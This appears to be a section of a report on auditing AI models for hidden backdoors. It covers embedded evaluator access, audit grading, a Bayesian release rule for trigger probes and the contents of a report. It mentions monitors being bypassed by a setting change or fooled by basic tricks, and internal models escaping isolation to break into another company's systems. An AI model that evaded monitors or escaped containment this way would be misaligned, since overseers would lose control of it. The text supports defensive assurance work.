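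### What evaluators proposed and tried in 2026

Embedded assessments come closest to putting these safeguards into practice. They give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In March 2026, one METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found that changing a single setting let agent traffic bypass it. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved. Neither assessment searched for planted backdoors, but the same access would let an assessor compare the tested weights with the deployed ones and see the whole log.

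The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting such assessments, and Anthropic's has promised ongoing access. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence and detailed public reports at least every quarter. They warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings, which would bias the sample of reviews. Unannounced checks at random times, which nuclear inspectors already use, would reduce this problem. They are harder to arrange at an AI company, which would have to provide vetted access at short notice and might need to pause large training runs.

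*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. An audit can already help an assessor who worries mainly about an outsider's backdoor, but an assessor who suspects the developer would need the fourth level. The paper also recommends that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. For trigger probes, that would mean after any change to the weights.

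Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's tools share components with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit therefore gets a 0 if the auditor runs the audited company's own model on self-reported logs, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

They also calculate how much such weaknesses might reduce the share of faults that get reported. An internal team uses a second AI agent from the same model family to look for faults that the first agent missed. If 90% of one agent's misses have a cause that also affects the other, the second agent catches only 9.9% of them. If the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, it reports 5.9% of the missed faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 90% and the 60% without measuring either, and other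 plausible choices give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation is a good reason to have a different model write or judge the probes, but it doesn't show how much that would help.

A published plan may also change what the developer does. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model a regulator that divides its attention among several kinds of harm and a developer who sees the division before deciding what to fix. In one example with three equal harms, dividing attention evenly leaves each at 84% of its original level. When the regulator concentrates on the harm it considers most serious, that harm ends at 69% and the other two at 95%. The regulator still does better overall because it cares most about the harm that fell furthest. The model is synthetic, and the developer's response does not always make matters worse. For trigger probes,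 the result suggests publishing how the triggers will be drawn but keeping the triggers themselves secret until the model is final.

### Cost, secrecy and access

Developers reasonably object that evaluators working inside a company will see trade secrets, including some unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, access limited to what the work requires, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They argue that an evaluator under strong restrictions could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival. Working on site also avoids sending access credentials over the internet, where a thief could intercept them and use them to steal the weights or insert a backdoor.

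Attackers can use a public log of trigger probes to learn what to avoid. The assessor can instead publish only the log's hash at first, show the full log to a regulator, and release the probes once they are no longer in use. Outsiders have to trust the regulator until then, but nobody can change the log unnoticed, because it would no longer match the hash.

Findings may also embarrass a company or become evidence in court. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing one. Charnock and colleagues reply that the risk is largely inherent in the purpose of an assessment, although the two sides can agree in advance on redactions and how to handle legal demands. This answer is weaker than their reply about trade secrets because it gives a reluctant company little reason to volunteer.

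Such an investigation can be expensive. The OpenAI investigation was meant to take two days on site, and its AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000. Few organisations are qualified to do this work. Standard contracts and a permanent point of contact would save some time, and OpenAI acknowledged that the incident had caused great cost and delay. Many safeguards for trigger probes are much cheaper, and publishing a hash, registering a plan and drawing prompts by lottery cost almost nothing, though 60 control models would need substantial funding.

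### The decision rule

Whether the evidence is good enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let D be the cost of needlessly delaying an untampered model, and M the cost of accepting a backdoored one. Accepting the model has an expected cost of P(backdoor) × M, and holding it back has an expected cost of P(no backdoor) × D. Accepting is better when the first is smaller. Dividing both sides by P(no backdoor) × M gives:

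accept if posterior odds < D/M

Dividing both sides by the prior odds turns this into a limit on the evidence:

accept if likelihood ratio or Bayes factor < (D/M)/(prior odds)

This is Kaur's release rule, used earlier in the running example. If a missed backdoor is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the factor must be below 0.49 for release. The assessor with the known hit rate of 0.01 (a factor of 0.049) can accept the model, and the one with the logarithmic prior (0.66) should hold it back. Both apply the same rule to the same data, so they need better evidence about the hit rate to settle their disagreement.

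At the known hit rate, the assessor could have accepted the model after 71 clean probes. The other assessor would need about 6,750 independent clean probes, which may be feasible if a machine writes and judges them.

### What one more probe is worth

A probe is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a needless delay costs $1 million and a missed backdoor costs $100 million. Before any probes, the assessor should hold the model back, at an expected cost of $980,000. Neither one clean probe nor one hit would change that decision, so a single probe has no value on its own.

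After 300 probes at a hit rate of 0.01, the assessor accepts the model if all are clean and rejects it otherwise. The only remaining cost comes from backdoors that the probes miss: 0.02 × 0.049 × $100 million, or about $98,000. The batch is therefore worth about $880,000. The same 300 probes are worth nothing to the assessor with the logarithmic prior, who would hold the model back whatever the results. Starting makes sense for this assessor only with a budget for well over 6,750 probes.

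Even after passing the threshold, the assessor should keep probing while the next probe is worth more than it costs. After 300 clean probes at the known hit rate, the model has a 0.001 chance of hiding a backdoor, and the next probe has a 0.01 chance of exposing it if it exists. Exposing it would save $100 million, so that probe is worth $1,000. If probes cost $1 each, the assessor should accept the model only after about 990 clean probes in total. If they cost $100 each because a person has to judge them, about 530 are enough.

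### When more probes cannot change the decision

Suppose an assessor thinks that 80% of plausible backdoors have triggers, such as secret phrases, that the available probes cannot reach. The factor is then 0.81 after 300 clean probes, and more probes cannot bring it below 0.8, so it will never reach 0.49. In such cases, Kaur recommends saying so openly and naming the other evidence that the decision relies on. The assessor can look for a different kind of evidence that lowers the odds, or make a missed backdoor less harmful. The table shows what each step would do on its own.

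| Step | What it changes | Factor needed | Factor after 300 clean probes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further step | Nothing | below 0.49 | 0.81 | Hold back |
| File matches the developer's fingerprint | Prior falls from 2% to 0.5% | below 1.99 | 0.81 | Accept |
| Scan of the weights finds nothing | Factor falls | below 0.49 | 0.45 to 0.56 | Unclear |
| Narrower permissions halve the possible loss | Cost ratio falls from 100 to 50 | below 0.98 | 0.81 | Accept |
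| Monitoring in use prevents 30% of the loss | Cost ratio falls from 100 to 70 | below 0.70 | 0.81 | Hold back |

The fingerprint row uses the earlier example in which three quarters of the prior came from tampering after release. A provenance check takes little effort and, under that assumption, would justify accepting the model without any probes. It would lower the odds of a backdoor much less if the assessor mainly suspected the developer.

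The table uses the scan likelihood ratio of 0.56 calculated earlier for Microsoft's scanner. That ratio allows for a 50% chance that the scanner could never find a real backdoor. If the scan and the probes miss backdoors independently, the combined factor is 0.45 and the assessor can accept, but the factor could be as high as 0.56 if they tend to miss the same ones.

Narrower permissions limit the damage even if no one finds the trigger. An attacker has much less to gain from a model that cannot read passwords, send data out or run commands. The assessor has to test these limits too, since the OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment through a flaw in a supporting service. Monitoring needs even more caution. Charnock and colleagues report that basic tricks reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors in METR's pilot, and that review often takes place after the harmful action.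 One advantage of monitoring over probing is that an attacker who uses a secret phrase has to reveal it in the monitored traffic.

### What a report should state

Readers will have different priors and stakes, so a report that states only "no backdoor found" or "probability 0.10%" is of little use to them. Kaur's reporting template has fields for the unit of testing, exact counts, the correlation between results, the hit and false-alarm rates, and the likelihood ratio. It has no field for who chose the probes or what they could leave out, which an assessor needs just as much. The table shows what a report on the running example might contain.

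| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model tested | Hash of the weights and settings, date of commitment, and whether the deployed system matches |
| Results | 300 independent single-prompt probes, 0 hits, 0 missing or incomplete records |
| Selection rule | Who wrote the pool, who drew the probes and how, the stopping rule, and who could withhold results |
| Hit rate | 0.01, with the control models used to measure it and how many the testers missed |
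| False-alarm rate | 0, with the number of untampered models tested |
| Likelihood ratio or Bayes factor | 0.049 at a hit rate of 0.01; 0.74 at 0.001; 0.66 under the logarithmic prior |
| Triggers not covered | Long conversations, other languages, future dates, secret phrases |

The report can include the assessor's prior and cost ratio, as long as it keeps them separate from the evidence. A government agency that starts with a 10% prior and considers a missed backdoor 1,000 times as bad as a delay needs a factor below 0.009 to accept the model, so it would reject the model on any of the three figures. A small company that starts with a 1% prior and considers a missed backdoor 20 times as bad as a delay would have accepted the model without a test.
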